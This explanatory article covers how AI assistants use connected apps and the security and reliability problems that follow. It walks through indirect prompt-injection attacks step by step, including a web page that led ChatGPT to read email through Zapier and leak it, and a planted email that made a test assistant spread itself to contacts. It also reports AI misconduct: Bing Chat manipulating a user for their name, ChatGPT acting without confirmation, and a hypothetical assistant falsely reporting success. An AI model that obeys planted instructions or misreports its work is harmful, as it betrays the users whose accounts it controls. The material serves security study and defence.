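# AI assistants that use other apps: security and reliability

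## Assistants that work by using other apps

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that people talk to in ordinary language. Its language model can only produce text, so companies make the assistant more useful by linking it to outside services, or connected apps, such as a mail account, a calendar, a shop or a company database. The assistant can then look up a flight or send a message for the user, and it may use several services in a row to complete a single request. This creates a security problem, because text that arrives through one app can lead the assistant to misuse another. It also creates a reliability problem, because the assistant has many chances to make a mistake in a long series of actions, with or without an attacker.

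The idea reached a wide public on March 23, 2023, when OpenAI announced plugins, add-ons that let ChatGPT use other companies' services. The launch post, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), named twelve companies that had built the first ones, including Expedia, OpenTable, Slack and the automation service Zapier. Jim Fan, an AI scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that if ChatGPT's debut was the arrival of the iPhone, plugins were the App Store. Yu (2023), in *The Internet is changing day by day*, reported this comparison and a later post in which Fan called the App Store just the beginning. In Yu's account, Fan said OpenAI's master plan was to make "an app that has everything". Yu's article is a machine translation from Chinese, so this phrase was probably translated from English and back, and Fan's original wording may differ.

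Plenty of people reached for the same comparison that day. Latent Space's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast that software developers recorded within hours of the announcement, set plugins beside the opening of Apple's store in 2008 and Facebook's opening of its Open Graph to developers in 2010. The parallel works well for the business side, where one company owns the platform and many others build on it. It works less well for security. On a phone the user opens each app, and the operating system keeps one app's data away from the next. In ChatGPT the assistant does the opening, and whatever the apps return ends up in the same text. The blogger Doug Belshaw describes this as an inversion of the app model, in which the app becomes something that the AI uses. ("Meta-app" might seem a good name for such an assistant, but Lloyd (2026), in *I spent 8 years building Google Sheets*, uses it for something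 else, apps that build other apps on the fly.)

Fan's reported posts are about platforms, not security, but the same article includes a security argument from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360. Two days after the launch, Zhou told a forum in China that open programming interfaces would give the AI hands and feet on every website, so anyone who overcame the AI would put the whole internet in trouble.

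### From plugins to the super app

Fan expected the everything app soon, but the first attempt at it, ChatGPT plugins, failed. In June 2023 the programmer Simon Willison, in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, relayed a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that plugins had not yet shown product-market fit, meaning too few people wanted the product as it stood. Willison used OpenAI's own browsing and code tools every day, but had found no outside developer's plugin worth keeping. One person's habits and a second-hand remark are weak evidence about millions of users. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI retired plugins in spring 2024, as MIT Sloan notes on its archived guide to them.

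People have offered two explanations. Matt Rickard, whom Willison quotes, blamed the interface. He argued that people who know what they want can usually get it with a few clicks on a website, while people who don't know will struggle to guide a model to it by chatting. The other explanation is that the models were too weak. In spring 2023, the program AutoGPT let GPT-4 set its own tasks and carry them out through plug-ins. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On AutoGPT*, found that it had accomplished almost nothing because it tended to lose focus, get stuck in loops and leave work half done. Operator, a later OpenAI agent, browsed sites and filled in forms for the user. Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's core product, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's new 'super app' boss hopes to persuade users*, that Operator came early and that the models were not ready.

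OpenAI tried again in October 2025, when it brought apps into ChatGPT conversations. It had changed both the interface and the models since the short-lived plugins, so it is hard to say which had held the plugins back. *OpenAI launches apps inside ChatGPT, with new Apps SDK* lists Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow as the first partners, with OpenTable, Uber and others to follow. The Information called the apps a "much improved version" of the plugins. PC Gamer's *Kiss goodbye to your smartphone OS* reported that Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, wanted the product to become "more like an operating system". Turley put its audience at 800 million people a week. OpenAI added a browsable store in December (Small, 2025, *OpenAI Just Opened a App Store for ChatGPT*). In November 2024, Anthropic had published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for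 connecting assistants to tools. When the programmer Vivek Haldar built a ChatGPT app, he found that the apps use MCP with some of OpenAI's own conventions added (*The Birth of a New Platform*).

The App Store half of Fan's comparison came true about two and a half years late. The other half was still a plan in June 2026, when Nolan reported that OpenAI meant to turn ChatGPT into a "super app". The term usually refers to platforms such as China's WeChat, which combine messaging, payments, food delivery and ride-hailing. OpenAI would start with its own products, merging ChatGPT with Codex, its coding agent, and, according to *The Age of the "Super App"* (Siegler, 2026), with Atlas, its web browser. Sottiaux told Nolan that the aim is a single agent that can plan a complicated trip and then book all of it.

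Siegler doubts that it will catch on. The model has never taken hold outside a handful of Asian markets, and apps that keep adding functions tend to become a mess of menus. An agent that picks its own tools might spare the user from searching those menus, though Siegler says only that AI could help. More important for security, Sottiaux said that Operator often had to work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, because it made mistakes when it had more freedom to conduct transactions. Sottiaux added that newer models can handle far more tools and work with more permissions because they follow the user's intentions more accurately. Each product in this line has therefore given the assistant more to read and more power to act.

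### How a request becomes an action

"The only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text," OpenAI wrote in the plugin announcement. The text can contain useful instructions, but some other process has to follow them. Assistants in 2026 still work this way, in a loop:

1. Software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read at this step. It holds the assistant maker's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of every available tool. A tool is one named operation, such as "send email", with a list of the inputs it needs.
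2. The model reads the context and writes either a reply to the user or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, for example the address, subject and body of an email.
3. Ordinary software picks up the call and sends it to the connected app, along with whatever credentials the user has granted.
4. The app returns a result, and the software adds it to the context.
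5. The model reads the longer context and writes again. The loop ends when it writes a reply instead of another call.

The model does not access the mail server or the calendar directly. Its only record of earlier steps is what the context holds, so the results of past calls affect every later choice.

Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* traces the techniques behind plugins back to WebGPT, OpenAI's early experiment with a model that browsed the web, and to two research projects. ReAct, from 2022, was a prompt template that got a model to alternate between reasoning and choosing among the available tools. Toolformer, from 2023, trained a model to make tool calls itself. Plugins added a simple way for outside companies to connect their services. A developer wrote a short file, the manifest, which pointed to the service's technical documentation and described the plugin in plain English.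 OpenAI's sample manifest, for a to-do list, has one description for the user and another for the model. The format did not require the two to agree, and when a user turned on a plugin, its documentation went directly into the model's context.

### Moving a dinner

Suppose a user has connected an assistant to mail, a calendar and a restaurant booking service, and types, "Move Thursday's dinner and tell the guests." The request leaves out the new date, the restaurant and the guests' names, so the assistant has to find them. Completing the request could plausibly take seven calls to these apps.

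| Call | App | What the assistant requests | What comes back into the context | Text an outsider could have written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calendar | Thursday's events | Dinner at 19:30, table for four, with Ana, Ben and Chloe; a notes field | The title and notes, if someone else sent the invitation |
| 2 | Mail | Recent messages that mention the dinner | Ben cannot make Thursday or Friday and suggests Saturday | All of it |
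| 3 | Calendar | Free evenings this week | Saturday and Sunday | None, if the tool returns only times |
| 4 | Booking | Tables for four on Saturday | 18:30 or 20:15, with a message from the restaurant | The restaurant's message |
| 5 | Booking | Move the reservation to Saturday, 20:15 | A confirmation, with the restaurant's terms | The terms |
| 6 | Calendar | Move the event to match | "Updated" | None |
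| 7 | Mail | Send the three guests the new date and time | "Sent" | None |

After the seventh call the model writes a reply telling the user that dinner is now on Saturday.

Calls 1 to 4 only look things up, but calls 5, 6 and 7 make changes, and their order matters if one fails. If the mail service goes down after call 5, the restaurant will expect the party on Saturday while the guests still expect it on Thursday.

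The last column marks untrusted content, meaning text or images that someone other than the user or the assistant's maker could have written. Even this ordinary errand involves a lot of it. Anyone who knows the user's address can add text to the result of call 2, and in many calendars a stranger's invitation appears automatically. Tool descriptions are also untrusted when another company supplies them, and they are in the context before the first call.

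In a conventional integration between the same apps, a programmer decides in advance which app calls which, with what data, and in what order. For example, the programmer might write a rule that whenever a reservation changes, the booking service updates the calendar entry and sends a standard notice to everyone on it. Whatever the notes field contained, the rule would copy it or ignore it without interpreting it. No such rule could have picked Saturday, because that choice came from a sentence in Ben's email. The assistant could make it only because the model reads the email and chooses the next call partly based on it.

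Connecting apps through an assistant also takes less integration work. Connecting each of the twelve launch partners to every other one by hand would take 66 separate integrations. With an assistant, it takes twelve descriptions, and the model works out the combinations as requests come in. However, this means nobody has examined the 66 combinations beforehand.

Researchers were exploring the same arrangement with AI models in place of shops and calendars. *HuggingGPT* (2023), from the same month as plugins, used ChatGPT to manage the many specialised models that developers share on the site Hugging Face. ChatGPT broke the user's request into subtasks, chose a model for each by reading the models' descriptions, ran the chosen models, and summarised the results. TaskMatrix.AI, also from 2023, applied the idea to programming interfaces in general. Wolfe, in *Language Models and Friends*, describes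 the common design as a language model that acts as a central controller, making a plan and delegating the specialised parts. Adding a new model to HuggingGPT required only a description, which is also what made plugins so easy to write.

HuggingGPT made its plan at the start, whereas the loop above chooses each call after reading the previous result. Planning first helps security because text that arrives later cannot add a step to a fixed plan. But the assistant also cannot adjust the plan to what it learns. If it had chosen Friday before opening the mail, it would have booked a table on an evening when Ben could not come.

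### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes what is likely to come next. That sequence includes the maker's instructions, the user's request, the description of the booking tool and the body of Ben's email. Developers label these parts and train models to give the user's words more weight than a tool result. But the labels are also tokens in the sequence, and training gives the model only a strong tendency to respect them, which can fail in a way that a rule enforced by software does not.

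Database programmers long ago faced a similar problem, known as SQL injection. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and carelessly written programs pasted the form's contents into their own commands and ran the result. The standard fix is to send the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. This fix is not available for a language model, which receives its instructions and the text of an email through the same input.

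Even with a second input, it would be unclear how to use it. Ben's "could we do Saturday instead?" is an outsider's request in untrusted content, and the assistant is right to take it into account. If a filter removed everything in the mailbox that sounded like a request, the assistant could no longer do the errand. The assistant needs to let Ben's message affect only the date of the dinner. That limit depends on what the user meant, which no label on the text can express.

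Prompt injection is the deliberate abuse of this weakness. An attacker supplies text that the model follows, although the attacker has no right to give the assistant orders. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the assistant, usually to get around the maker's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in untrusted content, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invitation, and the model follows them as if they came from the user, even if the user only asked a routine question.

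The indirect kind is more serious for an assistant with connected apps, because the attacker and the victim are different people. In the dinner example, an invitation's notes enter the context at call 1 and remain there while the assistant has tools to search and send the user's mail. The person who wrote the invitation cannot access that mail, but the assistant can. If the model treats the notes as an instruction, it can send out private messages with the mail tool at any later step. The attacker does not have to break into any of the apps, because the calendar works correctly when it delivers the invitation, and so does the mail service when it sends a message from an authorised account.

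App-by-app consent does little about this. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* explains that when a user connects a new app, the company discloses what types of data the app may receive, and that disconnecting the app ends its access immediately. These measures govern the data sent to the app, but the invitation is dangerous because of the text an app sends to the model and what the model then does with a different app.

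OpenAI knew of the problem before plugins launched. It reported in its announcement that red teamers, the testers it had asked to attack the system, had found ways for plugins without safeguards to perform prompt injection and send fraudulent email. On the Latent Space podcast that day, one of the developers mentioned the passage on red teaming, admitted to skipping it, and guessed that everyone else present had too. Within months, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had used a web page and two plugins to extract a user's private data. Willison (2023) reported having seen no earlier working demonstration of this kind.

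## 2023: ChatGPT plugins and the first attacks that crossed apps

Jim Fan, in WIRED's *CHATGPT UNLEASHED* (2023), described the next generation of ChatGPT as "like a meta-app", an app that uses other apps. A company that already ran a web service could turn it into a ChatGPT plugin with little work, mainly by writing two documents. One was the manifest, a short file with the plugin's name, descriptions and login method. The other was an API specification, which listed the operations that outside programs could request and the inputs each one needed.

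The specification followed a standard format, but the parts that guided the model were in ordinary English. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) includes a simplified version of the travel site Kayak's specification. It has a one-line summary of the flight search and a note that Kayak will approximate the departure point if the user leaves it out. ChatGPT used the manifest's description to judge whether a request called for Kayak, the summaries to choose an operation, and the notes to work out what data to send. It could also send details the user had not typed, such as their country and state. Kayak's servers then ran the search and returned a result for the model to interpret.

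Text from outside companies entered ChatGPT's context when the user enabled a plugin and again each time ChatGPT called it. Users could enable three plugins at once (Rickard, 2023, *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification*), and the text from all three went into the same conversation. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them, but they ran on the developers' servers, where their behaviour could change later.

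A plugin's result could also lead ChatGPT to call a different plugin, as a participant explained in *Plug-in Policies (irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms or instructions)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A flight search could therefore lead to a hotel booking, and text from one company's service could trigger a call to another company's service.

### Safeguards for one tool at a time

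At launch, OpenAI reported that its red team had found ways for plugins to carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information that ChatGPT sent them. OpenAI said it was using these findings to restrict risky behaviour, show users more clearly when plugins were operating, and decide how gradually to open access.

OpenAI put tighter limits on the tools it built itself. Its browser could make only GET requests, the kind that normally load a page, so it could not submit forms. Its code interpreter ran Python in a sandbox without internet access. Its retrieval plugin searched a user's own documents, and OpenAI judged that it had no external effects.

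These limits make sense for each tool alone, but combining tools weakens them. A GET request contains a web address, and whoever runs the server at that address can read all of it, including any data attached to the end. This poses little risk if the context holds only a question about the Oscars, as in OpenAI's own example. But if a mail plugin has added private messages to the context, loading a page can send them to an outside server. The ban on submitting forms also protects users less if another plugin can send email or make purchases.

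The sandbox has the same weakness. Code inside it cannot reach the internet, but the model reads the code's output and can pass it to any connected tool that can. Similarly, the retrieval plugin cannot send a document anywhere, but it places the document in the context, where the model can copy it into a call to another tool. OpenAI acknowledged that the limit to GET requests "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some risks.

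Soon after the launch, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the restrictions worked only if nobody used a different plugin to get around them. The broader criticism was that OpenAI had asked developers to write their instructions in plain English and relied on the AI to interpret them, which is a poor way to write secure software. Mowshowitz also objected to including Zapier in the first batch, since it could connect GPT-4 to nearly all of a person's private information and accounts. Apparently, anyone could already use more than 80 unreleased plugins by removing one parameter from a request, because the only checks ran on the user's side.

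Mowshowitz then conceded that developers with access to GPT-4 could already connect it to anything they liked, so plugins added no fundamentally new power. Plugins did make such connections easier to build and trust, and could teach everyone bad habits. OpenAI had also trained the model to use plugins, and outsiders could not easily copy that training. Even so, Mowshowitz doubted that the underlying change was very large.

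The concession holds better for the model's abilities than for its users' security. A programmer who connects GPT-4 to a personal mailbox knows which parts are connected and can decide what the model may do with them. Someone who picks three plugins from a store lacks that knowledge and is the person indirect prompt injection puts at risk.

### The theory of indirect injection

In February 2023, a month before plugins, Greshake, Endres and colleagues had already argued in *Not what you've signed up for* that when an application feeds retrieved text to a language model, processing that text is like running a program from a stranger. Earlier work had dealt only with direct prompt injection.

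The paper sorts the attacks by how the text arrives and what it does. An attacker can put the text on a web page that a search may turn up, send it in an email that an assistant will process, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The text may also be hidden in an image, or be a short first part that leads the model to fetch the rest. If the model follows the text, the harms can include stolen data, fraud, false summaries, blocked services and the spread of the injection to other people.

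Greshake and colleagues built a chat assistant with tools for searching, loading web addresses, reading and sending email, reading an address book and storing notes. They prepared all the content in advance, and none of the tools connected to a real system. In one test, a malicious email made the assistant read the address book and forward the same email to the contacts, so that it could reach their assistants too. In another, the assistant saved part of the injected text in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, which put it back under the attacker's control.

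The team also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, by hiding instructions in pages that it read through the Edge browser. The instructions were to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. Bing Chat devised its own means of persuasion. It drew a researcher posing as a journalist into conversation, obtained a name and pressed the researcher to follow a link. Bing Chat normally ended a session when a user typed in known tricks for evading its rules, but it did not catch the same tricks when they came from a web page.

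These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeeded. Some attacks were fragile. Injections aimed at GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The mail tests used a mock-up of a kind of assistant that few people yet had, though plugins soon made real ones available. That spring, Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity*, said that prompt injection went from a curiosity to a danger once people gave models tools.

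### From a web page to the mailbox

OpenAI began releasing plugins and browsing to the public on May 12, 2023, according to EDRM, an organisation for legal-discovery professionals. Within days, Johann Rehberger showed that a plugin for reading YouTube transcripts would pass on instructions planted in them. Willison, in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, called the attack, which was harmless, the first such attack on a ChatGPT plugin that he had seen in the wild.

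Rehberger next noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through the Expedia plugin when the user had only asked it to look at the page. An unwanted flight search does little harm, but a similar attack could do more through a plugin with access to private accounts. Zapier's plugin could read a user's mail, files and Slack messages once the user had authorised it.

The result was the attack that Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, reported on May 19. It used two plugins:

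1. The user asked ChatGPT to read a web page, and WebPilot, a browsing plugin, fetched it. The page contained Rehberger's instructions.
2. ChatGPT followed them and called Zapier, which retrieved the user's latest email under the permission the user had given it.
3. ChatGPT called WebPilot again, this time to load an address on a server under the attacker's control. The address contained a summary of the email.

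The attack did not require either plugin to malfunction. Its last step only loaded a web page, so allowing only GET requests would not have stopped it. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, points out that an attacker can plant instructions on a page without owning it, as long as they control some of its data. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reported that hidden text in PDFs could trigger other plugins as well.

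Rehberger called this "cross plugin request forgery", after a well-known attack on websites. There, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site or device that accepts its commands. The attacker can trigger an action but usually cannot see the reply. With plugins, the reply goes into the context, and the model can send it on. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* therefore warns that read-only operations are also exposed.

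### The confused deputy

Both attacks are confused deputy problems, a type that Norm Hardy, a software architect, named in 1988. *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

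The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy says the compiler's code had been correct until Tymshare added the extra permission. The problem was that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, but some programs needed more than two sources.

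Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file instead of typing a name, and a customer who had no capability for the billing file could not provide one.

In Rehberger's demonstration, ChatGPT is the deputy, and the user has given it access to the mailbox through Zapier. Like Tymshare's customer, the person who wrote the web page can refer to something private but has no right to access it. ChatGPT accesses it for them, using the authority the user gave it.

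But capabilities would not solve this problem in ChatGPT as well as they did in the compiler. The compiler used separate pieces of code for its statistics and its debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. ChatGPT writes a call to the mail plugin in the same way whether the instruction came from the user or from a web page, and Zapier receives only the call. If the model holds a capability for the mailbox, it can still use it to follow the page's instructions. To prevent this, something outside the model would have to track where each request came from.

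### A survey of the plugin store

Iqbal and colleagues looked for such weaknesses across the store. They downloaded the manifests and API specifications of all 268 plugins listed on June 6, 2023, and added a few later plugins. Over about two months, they listed possible attacks, checked the documents for them, and installed suspicious plugins to see how they behaved. They sorted the attacks by attacker and target, using "platform" to mean both ChatGPT and the company running it.

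| Attacker | Victim | Attacker's goals, with the number of plugins that showed the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin | User | Manipulate the user (37); collect personal data (35); take over an account (27); take over a computer (2); refuse service (2); favour partner plugins (none listed) |
| User | Plugin | Overload or crash the service (1) |
| Plugin | Platform | Take over the session (6); pollute training data (1); refuse service (none listed) |
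| Platform | Plugin | Take over requests meant for the plugin (1); steal its data (none listed); overload it (none listed) |
| Plugin | Another plugin | Take all requests on a topic (14); take the other plugin's requests (12); alter what reaches it (2) |

The numbers are counts of plugins capable of risky behaviour. The researchers mounted no attacks and found no proof of bad intent, and many of the problems could have been bugs or careless design. Two plugins for managing remote computers, for example, asked for sensitive access. One asked for passwords or private keys, and the other asked users to install its key on their machines. Either could have taken over a user's computer, but remote access was the service users wanted. The store also had two copies of a plugin called Upskillr from different developers. The researchers could not tell whether the suspicious copy was malicious, because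 its server did not respond.

The evidence for interference between plugins is better, because the researchers saw it happen. AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, had an instruction in its description to reply only in English. When a user enabled AMZPRO and typed a request in Urdu, ChatGPT answered in English, even though it never called the plugin. The harm was trivial, but the example shows that a plugin could control a conversation just by being switched on.

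Expedia had a commercial reason to do something similar. In its plugin description, it told ChatGPT in capital letters to use Expedia for any travel question. When the researchers enabled the plugin beside those of two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, ChatGPT chose Expedia without asking which one they preferred. In another test, they enabled two plugins that sold goods from the beauty shop Tira and asked for Tira's own, but ChatGPT sent the request to the other one.

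The data collection was also real, but again it was part of the service. PDF Exporter turned conversations into documents, and when a test conversation contained login details, ChatGPT sent them to the plugin along with everything else. (OpenAI's current *App guidelines* tell developers to keep inputs narrow and avoid "just in case" fields.) The platform's supposed hijacking of a plugin was probably a mistake by the model. When asked for shoes, ChatGPT gave product links on the site of Tira, which doesn't seem to sell shoes, and the links did not work. For several other attacks, such as plugins secretly sharing user data or ChatGPT querying a plugin without the user's knowledge, the study explains how they could happen but gives no example.

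OpenAI told the researchers that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that users and plugins were also at risk. At least one plugin's maker had already reported its problem to OpenAI, which had not fixed it even though no one else could. Iqbal and colleagues attributed many of the risks to plugins from outside developers, which may be malicious or buggy, and suggested several ways for a platform to rely on them less. One was to run each plugin in isolation, much as browsers separate websites, with a defined way to pass information between plugins, because the shared conversation exposed a user's dealings with one plugin to the others. Isolation would give up some of the convenience of letting the model combine services freely.

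### OpenAI's confirmation rule

On June 13, 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* introduced models trained to write structured tool calls for any developer's software, which made the connections Mowshowitz had described easier to build. OpenAI acknowledged the danger in the same announcement. It mentioned a proof-of-concept exploit in which untrusted data from a tool led the model to take unintended actions, and it listed the problem among open research questions. OpenAI said developers could protect their applications by taking information only from trusted tools and asking users to confirm actions such as sending email or making a purchase.

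The advice about trusted tools gives limited protection, because a trustworthy mail service still delivers messages from strangers. User confirmation was more practical, and OpenAI made it a condition for entering the plugin store. *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases* includes a reply to Dariel that quotes the rule that a plugin must enforce user confirmation "before taking an action", with Zapier as the example. Zapier had responded quickly to Rehberger's attack by adding a confirmation that required authentication. Without authentication, injected text could have made ChatGPT follow the confirmation link itself.

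Enforcement was weak at first. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* counted 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth, the standard way for users to let one service act for them in another. Rehberger tried a few of these and found more that a web page could misuse. One was Chat with Code, which a page could use to make a user's private code repositories public. He had contacted OpenAI at least four times about such problems and received little response.

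OpenAI kept the Chat with Code plugin in its store until a user complained on Reddit that ChatGPT had posted an issue, a public note about a software project, on GitHub by itself. This time there seems to have been no attacker. A few hours after the complaint reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, OpenAI removed the plugin because it did not ask users for confirmation. Other vulnerable plugins stayed in the store.

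The rule also left each developer to work out how to ask users for approval. In the forum thread *Implementing User Confirmation Flow in ChatGPT Plugin*, a developer reported that ChatGPT called a plugin without the user's explicit approval, even though the plugin's description required it. The developer then added a required input that accepted only certain phrases, and ChatGPT kept asking until the user typed one. This guards against a model that calls the plugin too readily, but probably not against an attacker, because the model fills in the input and a web page could supply the phrase. Zapier's check was stronger because ChatGPT could not complete it alone.

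Even perfect enforcement would have covered only actions, and Rehberger's attack needed only to read an email and load a web page, which both look like harmless lookups. ChatGPT now has an option to ask before reading an app's data as well as before changing it, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. In 2023, data could also leak without a second plugin, because ChatGPT could display images from outside servers and the request for an image could carry private data to whoever ran the server. Willison (2023) reported in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* that OpenAI did not begin safety checks on such images until December.

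## From 2023: why long chains of tool calls fail

Assistants also fail when nobody is attacking them. AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 set its own tasks, reached number one on the code-sharing site GitHub in spring 2023 despite getting stuck in loops and leaving work unfinished. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the favourable reports, such as those about market research, mostly described tasks that GPT-4 or Bing could already do with a little more prompting.

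Mowshowitz thought the loops would be easy to fix and expected rapid progress. AutoGPT splits a job into subtasks until each is small enough to do directly, so an agent that reliably completes subtasks of one size can combine them into larger ones. But if the subtasks are unreliable, the whole job is too, because each subtask starts from the result of the previous one.

### Six ways to spoil a dinner

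The task "Move Thursday's dinner and tell the guests" takes only seven calls to a calendar, a mailbox and a booking service, but six kinds of failure can occur in those calls.

| Failure | What the assistant does | How it comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Creates a new calendar event for Saturday instead of moving the old one | The user sees two dinners |
| Wrong input | Books a table for three, counting the guests but not the user | The party arrives and is a chair short |
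| Misread result | Takes Ben's email to rule out Thursday but not Friday, and books Friday | Ben writes back |
| Lost constraint | Books 20:15, although the user's standing instructions rule out dinners after 20:00 | The user notices the time |
| False report of success | Tells the user that the guests know, although the mail service rejected the message | The guests turn up on Thursday |
| Harmful side effect | Moves the dinner correctly, but forwards Ben's whole email to the other guests, including a private reason for missing Thursday | A guest mentions it, or nobody does |

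Ordinary software catches few of these errors. If the assistant asks for a table on February 31, the booking service rejects the call, the error message enters the context, and the model can try again. But the service would accept a request for a table for three or a table on Friday, because connected apps can check whether an input is well formed but not whether it matches what the user wanted.

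An error in one category can also cause or worsen errors in another. A misread email leads to a wrong date in the booking call, the calendar call and the message to the guests. A false report of success makes any earlier mistake worse, because it takes away the user's reason to check.

### Multiplying small chances of error

If a chain has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability p^n. A 20-step chain succeeds 82% of the time when p is 0.99, but only 36% of the time when p is 0.95. For the seven calls in the dinner errand, the figures are 93% and 70%. To complete 20 steps in nine runs out of ten, an agent would need to be right about 99.5% of the time at each step.

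Real tests of long chains give scores in this range. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets 108 tasks across 32 applications with 604 tools, most of them on MCP servers. In one task, an agent collects students' homework from email attachments, runs each program to check for errors, and enters the grades in a course system, counting only each student's latest submission. Each task has its own script that checks the outcome when the agent finishes. The highest-scoring model in late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks on one try and took 20.2 turns on average. Under the formula, that corresponds to a success rate of about 95.4% per turn.

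Scores on this benchmark, usually called Toolathlon, have since risen much higher. Agentpedia, relaying Anthropic's figures, puts Claude Fable 5 at 61.7% with an average of 19.8 turns, which corresponds to a success rate of about 97.6% per turn. If the formula held, roughly halving the chance of a mistake at each turn would have let Anthropic raise the score by 23 points.

However, the formula does not fit the details of the Toolathlon results. Li and colleagues divided the tasks into three equal groups by the number of turns that models typically needed. The longest group was about as hard as the middle one, and both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on it, so length alone does not explain the failures. The researchers suspect that models often fail because they stop before they have looked at everything available, which can happen in a task of any length.

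One reason for the mismatch is that errors are correlated. For example, an assistant might complete nine of ten dinner errands flawlessly but misread Ben's email in the tenth, so that calls 4 to 7 all concern the wrong evening. Then 66 of the 70 calls are right, or 94%. From that rate, the formula gives a 66% chance of a flawless errand, when the true figure is 90%. For the same number of errors, more runs are flawless when the errors are concentrated in a few runs.

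Agents also repair some of their mistakes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, using timeouts, failed logins and similar faults. Most models did almost as well as they had without the faults. An agent that faced that risk on every call and couldn't recover would get through ten calls only 11% of the time.

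The evidence from Toolathlon is more mixed. Across models, Li and colleagues found no significant link between how often tools returned errors and how often the model succeeded. They think error messages may even help the model learn how a tool works. But most models did worse in runs with tool errors than in runs without them. Both studies concern faults that produce a message or an obviously broken result. The agent that books a table for three gets a normal confirmation and no sign that anything is wrong, so silent mistakes probably compound more nearly as the formula predicts.

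Long tool outputs also cause problems. In roughly 15% to 35% of Toolathlon runs, depending on the model, a tool returned an excessively long output, such as a web page's full source code or an entire database. Most models succeeded less often in these runs, even though many of the tasks were logically simple, such as comparing prices.

### One success or eight in a row

A success rate averaged over many tasks doesn't show whether an agent will succeed at the same task again, which users care about. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this consistency, along with a test of customer service agents.

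The agent in τ-bench works for a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, look up the records, and make the right changes while following the company's written policy. The shop has 115 tasks, 15 tools and a database of 1,000 orders. The airline has 50 tasks, 13 tools and 2,000 reservations, and its rules are more complicated.

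The tools enforce some rules, so a call with an unknown payment method returns an error. Other rules exist only in the policy. For example, the airline's free baggage allowance depends on the customer's membership and cabin class, and the agent must work out for itself how many bags to charge for. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's replies contained any information the customer needed.

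Yao and colleagues define pass^k as the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all k separate tries, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k of those n tries, and C(c,k) of them contain only successes, so the estimate for the task is C(c,k)/C(n,k). An agent that succeeds in four tries out of five has an estimated pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%. Raising 4/5 to the third power instead gives 51%, but that method overstates the true figure on average.

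The measure separates agents that look the same on average. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time:

- One has a 60% chance on every task. Its pass^8 is 0.6^8, or 1.7%.
- The other always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. Its pass^8 is 60%.

Any other agent with a 60% average falls somewhere between the two. The agent with fixed strengths is much easier to use, because its user can learn which errands to give it. An erratic agent is still useful when a task is easy to retry and success is easy to check. Programmers, for instance, can run several attempts at a piece of code through automatic tests and keep one that passes. They use a different measure for this, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. This approach doesn't suit a restaurant booking, because a wrong attempt may already have changed something.

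In 2024 the best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in the shop, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it could handle some tasks dependably, but fewer than half as many as you would expect from its 61% average.

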